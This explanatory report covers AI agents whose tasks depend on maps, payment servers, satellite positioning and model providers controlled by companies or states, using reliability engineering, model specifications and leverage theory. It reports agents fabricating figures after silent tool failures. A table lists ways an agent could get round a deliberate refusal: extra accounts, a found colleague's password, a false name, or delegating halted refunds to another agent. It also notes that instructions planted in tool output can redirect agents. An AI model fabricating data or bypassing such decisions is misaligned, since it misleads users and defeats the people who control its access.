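# AI systems that depend on services controlled by states or third parties

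## What AI systems depend on and how a service can fail

AI systems that carry out practical tasks rely on services that other organisations run, such as satellite positioning, online maps, payment systems and AI models on rented computers. A fault in one of these services, or a decision by its owner, can change what the AI system does or stop it.

An *agent* is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a task over many steps by acting on other software. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists what such systems do beyond writing text: they read files, call tools, browse the web, edit stored data and work with other agents. A small courier firm, for example, might use an agent to plan its deliveries. Each morning the agent reads the orders, works out routes, follows the vans and pays the road tolls.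 It needs a language model, a map, a means of payment and the vans' positions, none of which the firm owns.

The language model belongs to a *model provider*, a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it. The agent reaches the model through an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. A map company supplies road data through another API. Payments go through a payment company's *tool server*, a program that offers tools to an agent. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Its documentation lists file systems, databases, calendars and the chat service Slack as typical things that a server makes available to an agent. The positions come from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS). The United States government operates GPS, the European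 Union has Galileo, Russia has GLONASS and China has BeiDou.

Each of these is a *dependency*, an outside service that a system needs to do its task. The *controller* of a dependency is the state, company or person that can change, limit or end it. Three companies and at least one state control the courier's dependencies.

A controller can change a service as well as cut it off. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists what the vendor of a hosted model decides: which version a model name refers to, which submodel receives a given request, which tools are active, how many requests a customer may send, and when a model retires. After such a change, the courier may notice only that the routes look different. A controller can also bargain by threatening to limit or end the service, and the concessions it can obtain this way are its *leverage*.

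### Dependencies beneath dependencies

Model providers also depend on services that other companies control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its own dependence in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gets its computing mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that between May and October it signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of additional computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, own stakes in it and buy its models. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first.

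Anthropic is moving some of its work to dedicated data centres, but partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of the power and facility contracts run for 20 years, and that some planned sites will burn natural gas on site to generate electricity. The courier's route plan may therefore one day depend on a gas supply that the courier doesn't know about.

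Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through the cloud companies. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, noted that 47% of the company's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google.

Layers like these make it hard to know whether a backup is independent. If the courier keeps a backup model from a different provider, but both models run in the same data centre, one power cut would take out both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which a single event takes down services that looked independent. Layers can also help, because a provider can do things the courier could not do alone. Anthropic, for example, has built software that spreads its work over several clouds and four families of chips. A customer can rarely tell from outside which of these situations it is in.

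### Three conditions, with and without a signal

A service can fail its users in three ways. It is *degraded* when it works badly, for instance slowly or only in part. It is *withdrawn* when someone ends it on purpose, for everybody or for one customer. It is *manipulated* when someone makes it give false results.

Whether any notice of the trouble reaches the agent is a separate matter. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, draw the line at the status that comes with each response. In a *signalled failure* the service reports the problem, for example with an error code or a timeout. In an *unsignalled failure* it reports success, but the data are missing, stale or false. The courier's agent could meet these cases:

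| Condition | Signalled | Unsignalled |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | Under heavy load, the map API answers half of all requests with an error code. | The map API ignores a misspelt "avoid tolls" setting and returns a normal-looking route. |
| Withdrawn | The provider has retired the model, and every request brings back an error. | The payment server no longer discloses the account balance. It returns the status "ok" with the word REDACTED in place of the figure. |
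| Manipulated | Hardly occurs, since whoever falsifies a result has no reason to announce it. A warning has to come from a separate check. | Someone imitates satellite signals, and the receiver places a van ten kilometres from where it stands. |

Misspelt settings are a common problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 public research APIs and found that 11 of them returned an apparently good answer despite at least one plausible mistake. They ignored a filter with the wrong name, dropped a filter value with a typo or cut a page of results short. No one had attacked these services, and they were working by their own standards. Ordinary maintenance can also cause failures. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) found that problems caused by changes in outside software were very common among agent faults, and warns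 that even a minor change to an API can disrupt the agents that use it.

The withdrawal of a service can start with a supplier further down the chain than the one the customer is watching. A state can act on the model provider, as the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, presented this as a risk for the company's investors.

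Interference with satellite signals falls in different rows of the table depending on its type. *Jamming* drowns out the signals and usually leaves the receiver with no position, which counts as degraded service. *Spoofing* imitates the signals so that the receiver computes a false position or time, which counts as manipulation. Text from a tool server can also be manipulated, and the harm can go beyond a wrong figure. Jing and colleagues describe how instructions hidden in a tool's output can redirect what an agent does next.

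A signal that a service has failed also has to reach the model. The *harness*, the code that carries out the agent's tool calls, sits between the model and its tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page describes two ways to report an error. A tool error comes back as a normal response with an error flag, and the model reads it. A protocol error, such as a request for a tool that does not exist, does not reach the model directly, so the model receives only what the harness passes on. If a service never answers and the harness sets no time limit, the model receives no signal and the agent keeps waiting.

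A service can fail without signalling an error. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of MCP tool servers for *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They used a language model to sort the threads and checked a sample by hand. Of the 13,824 failures they used to design their experiment, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed results with no error attached, and 9.7% were answers that came late or never. Iannillo and colleagues note that these are shares of reported failures, not failure rates in daily operation. People report what they notice, so the true share of unsignalled failures is probably higher than 19%.

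### What an agent can do about it

An agent that knows a service has failed can retry, switch, continue with less, or stop and report.

Retrying helps only with brief faults. In the sample studied by Iannillo and colleagues, 91.3% of the failures were lasting, although they note that public bug reports overrepresent lasting failures. Retrying can also do damage. A toll payment may time out after the money has left the account, and a second attempt would then pay twice.

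*Failover* is an automatic switch to an equivalent service from another source, such as a second map company. A *fallback* is a switch to a different way of doing the task when the usual service fails. For example, if satellite positions are unavailable, the agent can message the drivers to ask where they are.

The agent might continue with less by planning the day without live traffic data and marking every arrival time as rough. If that is unsafe, it can make a *safe stop*, ending or pausing the task in a state that does no harm, and tell the dispatcher why. Stopping makes some of the courier's parcels late, but a safe stop is much harder to arrange for a drone in the air.

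*Graceful degradation* means that a system that loses a dependency keeps the functions that remain safe and reports which ones are gone. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), similarly advises developers to have the system try an equivalent tool, then a reduced service, then hand the matter to a person. It lists a fallback that lowers quality without telling users among the common mistakes. In the courier's office, for example, if the map API reports an error and the agent plans with last month's map without telling the dispatcher, the agent has turned a signalled failure into an unsignalled one for the dispatcher.

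The right choice depends on why the service failed, which the agent often cannot tell. An "access denied" message looks the same whether the courier's credit card has expired or a government has ordered the provider to cut off a whole country. Waiting an hour might make sense if a server is overloaded, but it won't help if a government has ordered the cutoff.

### Why agents differ from ordinary software

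A conventional program usually halts when data are missing. A route planner that expects a number and receives nothing produces an error, which someone then investigates. A language model can keep writing when data are missing and fill the gap with a plausible value. *Fabrication* is stating as fact a value that no tool returned or that the returned data cannot support.

Sethi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a bank account balance. The tool returns the status "ok", but with the characters "#Zx!!" where the amount should be. An honest agent reports that the service returned something unreadable, while a fabricating agent might answer that the balance is $4,182.30. Passing on "#Zx!!" as the balance also counts as fabrication.

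*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a case from a personal assistant system in daily use. A logging bug saved an error page among the system's stored news items. A language model later in the process treated the error text as news. It wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models) and sent it to the user as a routine digest. Every automatic test still passed. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

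AI systems differ from ordinary software in how they handle failures, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Conventional programs also ignore errors and calculate with incomplete data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an experiment in which a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. A spreadsheet would have made the same mistake. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model can also give a fluent answer when a tool returns nothing usable. Its advantage is that it can read an error message that no programmer foresaw and look for another way to reach the goal.

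A false total is much worse for whoever receives it than an honest report that the data are unavailable. Kaynar and colleagues point out that others can recover from an honest report. But a false total goes into the accounts, and nobody has a reason to check it. In their tests, between 6% and 26% of runs with a deliberate fault ended in a false total, depending on the model.

### Where the evidence comes from

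Several fields study these failures, and their methods have different limits. Reliability theory shows which designs can survive the loss of a part, provided its assumptions hold, especially that backups fail independently. It does not show whether anyone builds systems to those designs. Political and economic theories of leverage predict when a threat to cut off a service should work, but researchers need real disputes to test those predictions.

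Fault-injection experiments come closest to showing cause and effect. Researchers deliberately break a tool at a known moment and compare the agent's answer with the correct one. Kaynar and colleagues did this with 30 tasks and nine types of fault. But the researchers choose the faults, so a fabrication rate measured in the laboratory is weak evidence of how often agents fabricate in real use.

Outage statistics from model providers measure how often services fail and for how long, but only for failures that the providers detect and publish. Audits can catch failures missing from those statistics because auditors compare the service delivered with the one promised, though only for the services and days they sample. Field data on satellite navigation show large-scale deliberate interference, mostly with ships and aircraft, but are not direct evidence about language models.

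Case reports give the order of events and sometimes the motives. They show that a failure can happen, but not how common it is. Wu's study covers 22 incidents over eight weeks in a single system, which Wu runs. Wu classified the failures with an AI model, Claude, and without independent reviewers. The study includes only incidents that had at first gone unnoticed, and people found about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something wrong in the output. The count excludes any failures that no one had noticed by June 2026.

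## Reliability theory: how to design a system that can lose a service safely

The *availability* of a service is the share of time it works. A service that is available 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. An agent that needs several such services is down more often than any one of them.

### Services in series and in parallel

Services are in *series* when a task needs all of them. If they fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them work at a given moment is the product of their availabilities:

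A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

The courier's agent needs a language model, a map, a payment service and satellite positions. If each works 99% of the time, all four are available 0.99⁴ = 96.06% of the time, so the agent lacks at least one of them for about 345 hours a year. Removing one dependency raises availability to 97.03% without any new equipment.

Services are in *parallel* when any one of them is enough for the task. The task then fails only if all of them are down at once, so their shares of downtime multiply. Suppose the courier has two model providers, each down 1% of the time (a round number; measured uptime varies by provider). Both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, so the pair is available 99.99% of the time.

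That result depends on independence. Suppose instead that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, such as power cuts at a data centre that both of them rent. Each provider's 1% then consists of 0.1% shared downtime and 0.9% of its own. The courier has no model when the shared cause strikes, or when the two providers' own failures happen to overlap:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

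Availability falls to about 99.89%, or 9.5 hours of downtime a year, almost eleven times as much as before. A third provider in the same data centre would save only 42 minutes, while halving the shared downtime would save more than four hours. Engineers call this the *beta-factor model*, where beta is the share of failures with a common cause. The calculation is simple, but a customer like the courier can seldom find out the value of beta.

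The calculation also assumes that the agent notices every failure and switches at once. If it notices only 80% of them because the rest are unsignalled, the share of time without a correct answer for the two independent providers becomes 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00208. That is 18 hours a year instead of 53 minutes, a larger increase than the shared data centre causes.

### Timeouts and retries

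An agent can notice some failures with a *timeout*, the longest time it will wait for an answer. Without one, each stuck request holds on to memory and a network connection, and enough of them can bring down the waiting program. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains how Amazon's engineers pick the limit. They decide what share of good requests they are willing to give up on, for example 0.1%, and then look up the time within which the other 99.9% normally finish. If the limit is too short, a slight slowdown can cause an outage, because every request times out and every client tries again.

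After a timeout the client can retry, but an immediate retry adds load to a service that may already have too much. Clients therefore wait, and they wait longer after each attempt. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the rule in the company's newest client software, which customers still have to switch on:

wait = r × min(20 seconds, b × 2ᵏ)

Here k is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on, and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The base b is 50 milliseconds after a brief fault such as a dropped connection, and one second after a message that the client is sending too many requests. With the one-second base, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, then 20 seconds for every later retry. By default the client gives up after three attempts, including the original request.

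Random waits, which engineers call *jitter*, spread out the retries when many clients fail together. If a thousand clients lose their connection at the same moment and all wait exactly 50 milliseconds, they will all try to reconnect at once.

Retries can also multiply. Suppose the courier's agent calls a tool server, the tool server calls a map company, and the map company queries a database that is overloaded and failing. If the agent, the tool server and the map company each try a request three times before reporting an error, one request becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries, which add to the overload. Engineers call this a *retry storm*. AWS calculates that five layers would produce 243 queries.

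The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry. A retry at the top repeats work that the lower layers had already finished, but the load stays bounded. AWS's client software also keeps a quota of 500 retry tokens. A retry after a brief fault uses 14 tokens, which the client gets back only if that retry succeeds. A request that succeeds the first time restores one token. When the tokens run out, the client reports errors immediately. An agent has another layer of retries that developers can easily overlook, because the language model may respond to the final error message by calling the tool again.

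### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is code that temporarily stops calls to a failing service. It has three states. In the *closed* state, calls go through and the breaker counts failures. When failures pass a threshold, it switches to *open*, and every call gets an immediate error without reaching the service. After a pause, it becomes *half-open* and lets a trial call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and reopens if it fails.

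For agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests opening the circuit breaker when half of all calls fail within 60 seconds or after five consecutive timeouts, then trying again after 30 seconds. It recommends a breaker for every external dependency and calls breakers the single most effective control against cascading failures.

Other engineers at the same company are less keen on circuit breakers. Brooker (2022) points out in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that large services usually fail only in part. A database may keep customers A to H on one machine and the rest on others. If the first machine is overloaded, opening the breaker cuts off everyone, including customers whose data are fine, while leaving it closed does nothing about the overload. To cut off only the affected customers, the client would need information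 about how the service divides its data, which it usually lacks and mostly shouldn't have. AWS's essay on retries adds that breakers are hard to test and can slow recovery, and it favors the token budget.

The suggested thresholds also depend on steady traffic. If an agent makes only two calls in a minute, one error produces a 50% failure rate. A small firm like the courier would do better to count consecutive failures and to keep separate breakers for functions that can fail separately, such as looking up an address and planning a route.

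### When a failed call has already worked

As with the courier's toll payments, a retry can repeat an action that has already worked. Suppose a parcel arrives broken, and the courier's agent asks the payment service to refund the customer $40. The service sends the money, but the network loses the confirmation. The agent times out, treats this as a brief fault and tries again, so the customer receives $80.

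*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines a call as *atomic* if its response always matches what happened in the world. The refund was a *non-atomic failure* because the call returned an error even though the money had moved. The paper describes three other kinds: a change may take effect but not show up yet when the agent looks, only part of a change may take effect, or another process may have altered the record since the agent last read it.

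One protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the client attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. With a key, the refund goes like this:

1. The agent's harness creates a key for this refund and stores it.
2. It sends the request with the key. The service pays $40 and saves its response under the key.
3. The confirmation gets lost, and the harness sends the same request with the same key.
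4. The service recognises the key, returns the saved response and pays nothing.

Amazon Pay works this way, and it returns an error if a second request has the same key but different values. This is useful because a language model might reword a request or change an amount when it retries. The harness should create the key, because if the model wrote a new one for each attempt, the service would treat each retry as a new request.

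Not every service accepts such keys. Google's API design standard, for example, makes a request ID for this purpose optional. Without a key, the agent can check whether the action has already happened before it retries. In the approach Mansoor and colleagues tested, the agent looks up the current state and concludes that the refund exists, that it doesn't, or that it can't tell yet. It retries only if the refund doesn't exist. If it can't tell, it waits and checks again. This sharply reduced duplicate actions in their simulated tests.

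The check has to cover the whole result. If the agent only checks that a refund record exists, it will accept one with the wrong amount. If the service is slow to show changes, the agent may also see no refund and send a second one. An idempotency key prevents this duplicate, so an agent that handles money should use both a key and a check where it can. If neither is available, a person should decide whether to risk paying twice or not paying at all.

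### The dispute over fallback

Retrying won't help if the map service stays down all day. Engineers disagree about whether the agent should then have another way to do the job.

Supporters of fallback want the switch to be automatic. AWS's guidance for agents recommends a chain of alternatives for each critical tool, ending with a person. It advises keeping the order in a central list of tools, so that developers can change the order without rewriting every agent. Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash argue that retries and spare copies of a service are useless when the connection to it has failed, and that a fallback path ensures the call succeeds whatever happens to the usual path.

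AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, disputes this. Gabrielson writes that Amazon almost never uses fallback because, in its experience, a fallback improves the odds of success without guaranteeing it, and often makes an outage worse. The argument goes back at least to 2006, when *Modes Considered Harmful*, an essay on an internal Amazon blog, measured a system's complexity by its number of modes. A fallback adds a mode that the system enters only when something else is already going wrong.

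Gabrielson's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product. The data came from a supply chain database that could not handle so many queries, so each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers. As a fallback, the server queried the database directly if its cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses, which used the same database, stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

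Gabrielson uses cases like this to argue against fallbacks. Fallback code rarely runs, so a bug can go unnoticed for years, and by then the developers have forgotten how the code works. Tests are unlikely to reproduce the conditions in which it runs. In 2001, stopping one cache in a test would not have revealed the problem, which came from many caches failing together. A fallback is also usually worse than the normal method in some way, or the company would use it all the time.

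The 2001 outage shows that a fallback can turn a minor fault into a major one. A single case can't show how often that happens, and the number of failures that other fallbacks have prevented unnoticed is unknown. The mistake in 2001 was to send the extra load to a database that other critical work shared. An independent fallback would have avoided this common-cause problem.

Supporters of a second path can reply that constant use would expose its hidden bugs, and Gabrielson accepts this. A service can run both methods all the time and choose at random between their answers, so that a bug in either one soon shows. Gabrielson calls this failover instead of fallback. It resembles *constant work*, a pattern that the Amazon engineer Colm MacCárthaigh named in an essay reprinted in All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023). If a system always sends its spare requests,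 a failure adds no extra load. The courier would have to pay for two route plans every morning. It couldn't pay each toll twice as a test, but it could send half its payments through each provider.

Another approach is to fetch data before the system needs it. AWS sends login credentials to the servers its customers rent. These stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the system that issues the credentials breaks. The courier could download a map every night. A stored copy also gives it some time if the map company withdraws the service, as long as the licence still allows the courier to use the map.

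Rehearsing failures takes fewer resources but gives weaker evidence that a system can lose a service safely. AWS advises teams to inject failures every quarter in a test environment. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* adds a type of test that teams often forget, in which every service responds but the work still fails, for example because a supplier has changed the format of its data.

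Amazon's two sets of advice differ partly because they concern different systems. A website with millions of visitors can overload a database when it switches. The courier's agent makes only a few dozen calls, and its last fallback is a dispatcher with a phone, so the risk from load is small. The risk from hidden bugs is probably greater for agents than for websites, because a second language model may interpret the same instructions differently. The AWS guidance gives the example of switching from one Claude model to a smaller one. That only counts as failover if someone has tested both models on the same work and found them equivalent.

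### When stopping is unsafe

If every alternative fails, the system has to stop or carry on without the service. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car might stop in its lane, pull over or drive back to its depot, depending on what has failed. At the lower levels of automation, a human driver has to bring the car to this state, but at the two highest levels the car must be able to reach it alone.

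A fallback state minimises risk but seldom eliminates it. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. If the car has lost its online map but its cameras and brakes still work, driving slowly to the next lay-by is safer, provided it can do so without the map. Designers must therefore ensure that the procedure for reaching a safe stop has fewer dependencies than normal operation, and none whose failure is likely to have triggered the stop.

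A stop that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe when a whole fleet stops at once. If a fleet loses a shared service, all its cars may stop within minutes and block roads that ambulances need. Stranded robotaxis have already created this danger.

A drone has no safe way to stop in the air. If it switches off its motors, it falls. Hovering drains the battery, and without satellite positions the drone may drift with the wind. Landing straight down could put it on a motorway, and flying home requires the position it has just lost. Its designers have to choose among these options in advance for each part of the flight, and a drone over open fields should probably behave differently from one over a crowd.

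Software agents can also stop at a bad point in a task. Suppose the courier's agent handles a lost parcel by refunding the customer, cancelling the delivery and telling the driver. If it stops after the refund, the driver may still deliver a parcel the customer hasn't paid for. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, lists precautions for such cases (OpenAI, 2025). Before a step that it can't undo, the model should consider saving a backup, doing a trial run, and recording its actions and how to reverse them. A dispatcher who finds the work half done can then finish it or undo it.

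### Faults and decisions

The techniques so far treat a failure as an accident, but a service may also stop because someone with the right to stop it has chosen to. Recovering from a fault restores something the agent was allowed to use. If an authorised party has refused or ended access, getting round that decision is not recovery, even if it uses the same methods.

| What happens | Acceptable response | Getting round the decision |
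|---|---|---|
| The map company limits requests per hour. | Wait, or ask for a higher limit. | Open extra accounts to multiply the limit. |
| The agent may not open a customer's file. | Report this and ask the file's owner. | Use a colleague's password found in another file. |
| The map company ends the contract. | Switch to another company that the dispatcher has approved. | Get the same maps under a false name. |
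| The dispatcher halts all refunds. | Stop, and list the refunds still due. | Ask a second agent to issue them. |

Software already makes part of this distinction between an outage and a refusal. According to AWS, its client retries after a lost connection or an overload, but passes an "access denied" error back immediately. Repeating the same request would fail again. An AI agent, however, may look for another login or another route. This persistence is useful in an outage but becomes a problem when access has been denied.

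The agent often can't tell whether a refusal is a fault or a decision. If it treats a fault as a decision, it asks a person about a problem it could have fixed, and some parcels arrive late. The opposite mistake can be more serious, because the agent may break a contract, a law or a security rule before anyone can object. So an unclear refusal should count as a decision until someone with authority says otherwise. A drone that loses access to a service in flight may still land, because stopping safely with its remaining functions doesn't bypass any restriction.

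The right to decide has limits too. A map company can end its own service, but it can't forbid the courier to buy maps elsewhere. An attacker with an administrator's stolen password can end a service without any right to do so. To the agent, this looks the same as a legitimate withdrawal, so it should report what it sees and let people decide whether the withdrawal was legitimate.

### What developers' specifications ask of models

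The companies that train the models have published rules on some of these points. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so and try to follow the rest of its instructions. When it acts for a user, it must keep to an agreed scope that sets out what it may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. If it can't finish within that scope, it must tell the user and seek approval, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. The same limits apply to any agents it passes work to. It may not make evading shutdown or collecting credentials a goal of its own.

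Under the same version, instructions in tool output have no authority. This matters in an outage because an error message might contain an instruction to send requests to a different server, and an attacker could have written it. The model should treat the message as information and check with the user before taking any risky step.

OpenAI has revised the Spec more than once since then. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the version of October 29, 2026, which is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar overall to its predecessor. A new rule says the model should not circumvent restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This rule applies directly to withdrawn services and covers the agent in the table that asks a second agent to issue refunds.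 Under another new section, the model should support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, a change that Mowshowitz regretted.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It expects Claude to meet obstacles in long tasks, such as a denied permission, and warns it not to conclude that a safeguard doesn't apply just because that would make the task easier to finish. Claude may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified. Waiting for a person takes time, so the constitution asks Claude to look for ways to keep working, but to take special care before destructive actions.

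These documents are evidence of what the companies want their models to do, but only weak evidence of what the models actually do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current models, and explains that training can miss unusual situations. A rare outage is one such situation. Anthropic likewise accepts that Claude may fall short of its constitution. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

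So the courier shouldn't rely on the model alone to enforce the limits. OpenAI's October 2025 version suggests recording the agreed scope in a fixed format, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the surrounding software can enforce it. A daily cap on refunds in the payment account, for example, still applies when the model misreads an error and keeps trying.

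## Political and economic theory: the leverage of whoever controls a service

Whoever controls a service can benefit from the power to end it without using that power. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of leverage since the 1940s, at first in trade between countries. Much of their reasoning also applies to a map company or a model provider.

### Dependence as a source of power

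The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's trade with its eastern and south-eastern neighbours, argues that trade gives a country power in two ways. Through the *supply effect*, the country builds up stocks and moves its purchases to reliable partners. Through the *influence effect*, it gains power over any partner that would suffer badly if the trade stopped. Barry Eichengreen, in an essay on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today when governments stockpile rare earths.

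Leverage can arise without anyone planning it. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), by the political scientist Harrison Wagner, quotes a passage in which Hirschman writes that such power is already latent in "harmless" trade between a large country and a small one. Before Hitler took power, Germany had already turned towards neighbours that were also debtors with weak currencies, because it shared their financial position. A model provider likewise gains leverage just by selling something that customers come to rely on.

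How much leverage the controller of a service has depends on what its users could do instead. In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish two kinds of dependence. *Sensitivity* is how much a change hurts before the user has adapted. *Vulnerability* is how much it still hurts after the user has done what it can to adapt. If two countries each import 35% of their oil, a price rise hurts both, but one that can switch to its own oil at moderate cost is much less vulnerable.

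Keohane and Nye use grain sales in the early 1970s to show why the difference between sensitivity and vulnerability matters in bargaining. Soviet purchases drove up American food prices, so both countries were sensitive to the trade. But if the sales had stopped, the United States could have stored its grain or given it away as aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The courier's sensitivity can be measured by the share of its work that goes through one model provider. Its vulnerability depends on how long replacing that provider would take and how much it would cost.

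### Hubs that let a state watch or cut off others

These theories mostly concern pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks, where most traffic tends to end up passing through a few *hubs*. This happens because newcomers join the service most others already use, which makes it more attractive to the next newcomer.

One hub is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 SWIFT linked about 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year, a much larger dependency than the one its founders had feared.

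A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

Both effects require a hub that users can't easily avoid, and a state with physical or legal authority over it. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. The state also needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operator, and watching users requires different powers from cutting them off. At SWIFT, the United States could do both as long as its European allies agreed. On the internet it could watch, because so much traffic passed through American companies and cables. But in 2019 it had no legal means to make those companies cut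 others off, and several administrations had thought an open internet served the country better.

Both effects are possible with AI services. A model provider receives every prompt, and the courier's prompts contain its customers' names and addresses. The provider can also close the courier's account. The legal gap that Farrell and Newman found has narrowed for AI models, since the US government compelled Anthropic to withdraw two in June 2026.

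Still, a model provider is a weaker hub than SWIFT. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT on its own because other banks use it, whereas the courier can change models without asking anyone. Farrell and Newman make a similar exception for oil, which has enough sellers that no single point controls the market. The stronger hubs in AI are probably the cloud and chip suppliers that competing model providers share.

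Farrell and Newman describe their histories of SWIFT and the internet as a plausibility probe. Two cases can show that the mechanisms exist, but not how often a state that controls a hub gets what it wants.

### What a cut-off costs each side

A simple model puts numbers on vulnerability. If a controller cuts off a user, the user loses:

loss = daily loss × days needed to switch + cost of switching

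Suppose a national parcel company runs its deliveries with an agent like the courier's and loses $2 million for every day without a language model. If it needs 30 days to move to another provider, it would lose $60 million in a cut-off, plus the cost of switching. If it needs only two days, it would lose $4 million, plus the cost of switching. As long as switching is cheap, the most that the company would give up to keep the same service is more than nine-tenths lower in the second case.

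Being able to switch in two days therefore saves $56 million in a cut-off. If the preparation costs $2.8 million a year, it pays for itself when the chance of a cut-off is above 5% a year. It can be worthwhile at lower odds too, because a company that can leave quickly gets better terms even without a cut-off.

A controller that cuts off a customer also loses revenue, trust and future customers. Suppose the parcel company pays its provider $6 million a year and would have stayed for three more years. By cutting it off, the provider loses $18 million in revenue. If the provider sells $1 billion a year to others, and loses 2% of those sales for three years because of the news, it loses another $60 million. The total of $78 million is more than the parcel company would lose.

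The parcel company may therefore doubt the threat. By the time the provider carries it out, the company has refused the concession, so the provider needs another reason to accept the loss, such as showing other customers that it carries out its threats. More than three-quarters of the provider's loss in this example comes from the reaction of other customers, which gives the provider a motive to use methods they are less likely to notice.

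### Pressure without a full cut-off

A provider could slow its answers slightly. Suppose this costs the parcel company $100,000 a day, a twentieth of the daily cost of a cut-off. After 200 days the company has lost $20 million, five times what it would lose in a cut-off if it could switch providers in two days. The damage grows because the company never starts to switch. It may blame its own software or expect the trouble to pass. The provider keeps its fees, alarms no other customers, and may not have broken the contract.

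Hidden degradation of a service can weaken a user, but it becomes leverage only when someone tells the user, perhaps privately, what would make the service improve, because a company unaware that it is under pressure can't know what to concede. Ideally for the controller, the target understands why the service has slowed and everyone else takes the slowdown for a fault.

A controller can also maintain the existing service but restrict access to improvements or extra capacity. It might offer its newest model, or spare capacity during a shortage, only to customers or countries that cooperate. Even with its existing service intact, the parcel company may lose $50,000 of business a day, or about $18 million a year, if its rivals plan their routes with a better model. Switching providers won't help if no other provider has an equally good model.

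Favours can create leverage too. Wagner notes that in the 1930s Germany paid its eastern neighbours more than world market prices for their exports. Suppliers that grew used to the higher prices stood to lose if Germany stopped buying. A discount on computing could work the same way.

### When the controller takes orders from a state

A state can have power over a company that itself has leverage over its customers. SWIFT's founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, and they put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London. Governments later used SWIFT for political purposes.

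If a government orders a provider to cut off the parcel company, the provider bears the $78 million loss, while the government gets any concession. A government may therefore make threats that the provider would never make on its own behalf. The provider can resist in court or by lobbying, and a government that often damages its own companies will eventually have less to threaten others with.

Government orders also affect which backups are useful. A second American provider protects the parcel company against a decision by the first, but not against a US government order that binds both. With GPS, a state runs the service itself, so there is no company that might object.

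### Does the leverage work?

Wagner argues that dependence does not by itself give the controller of a service political influence. A controller in a strong position can use its advantage to raise its price. It gains by asking for a political concession instead only if it values the concession more than the other side values withholding it.

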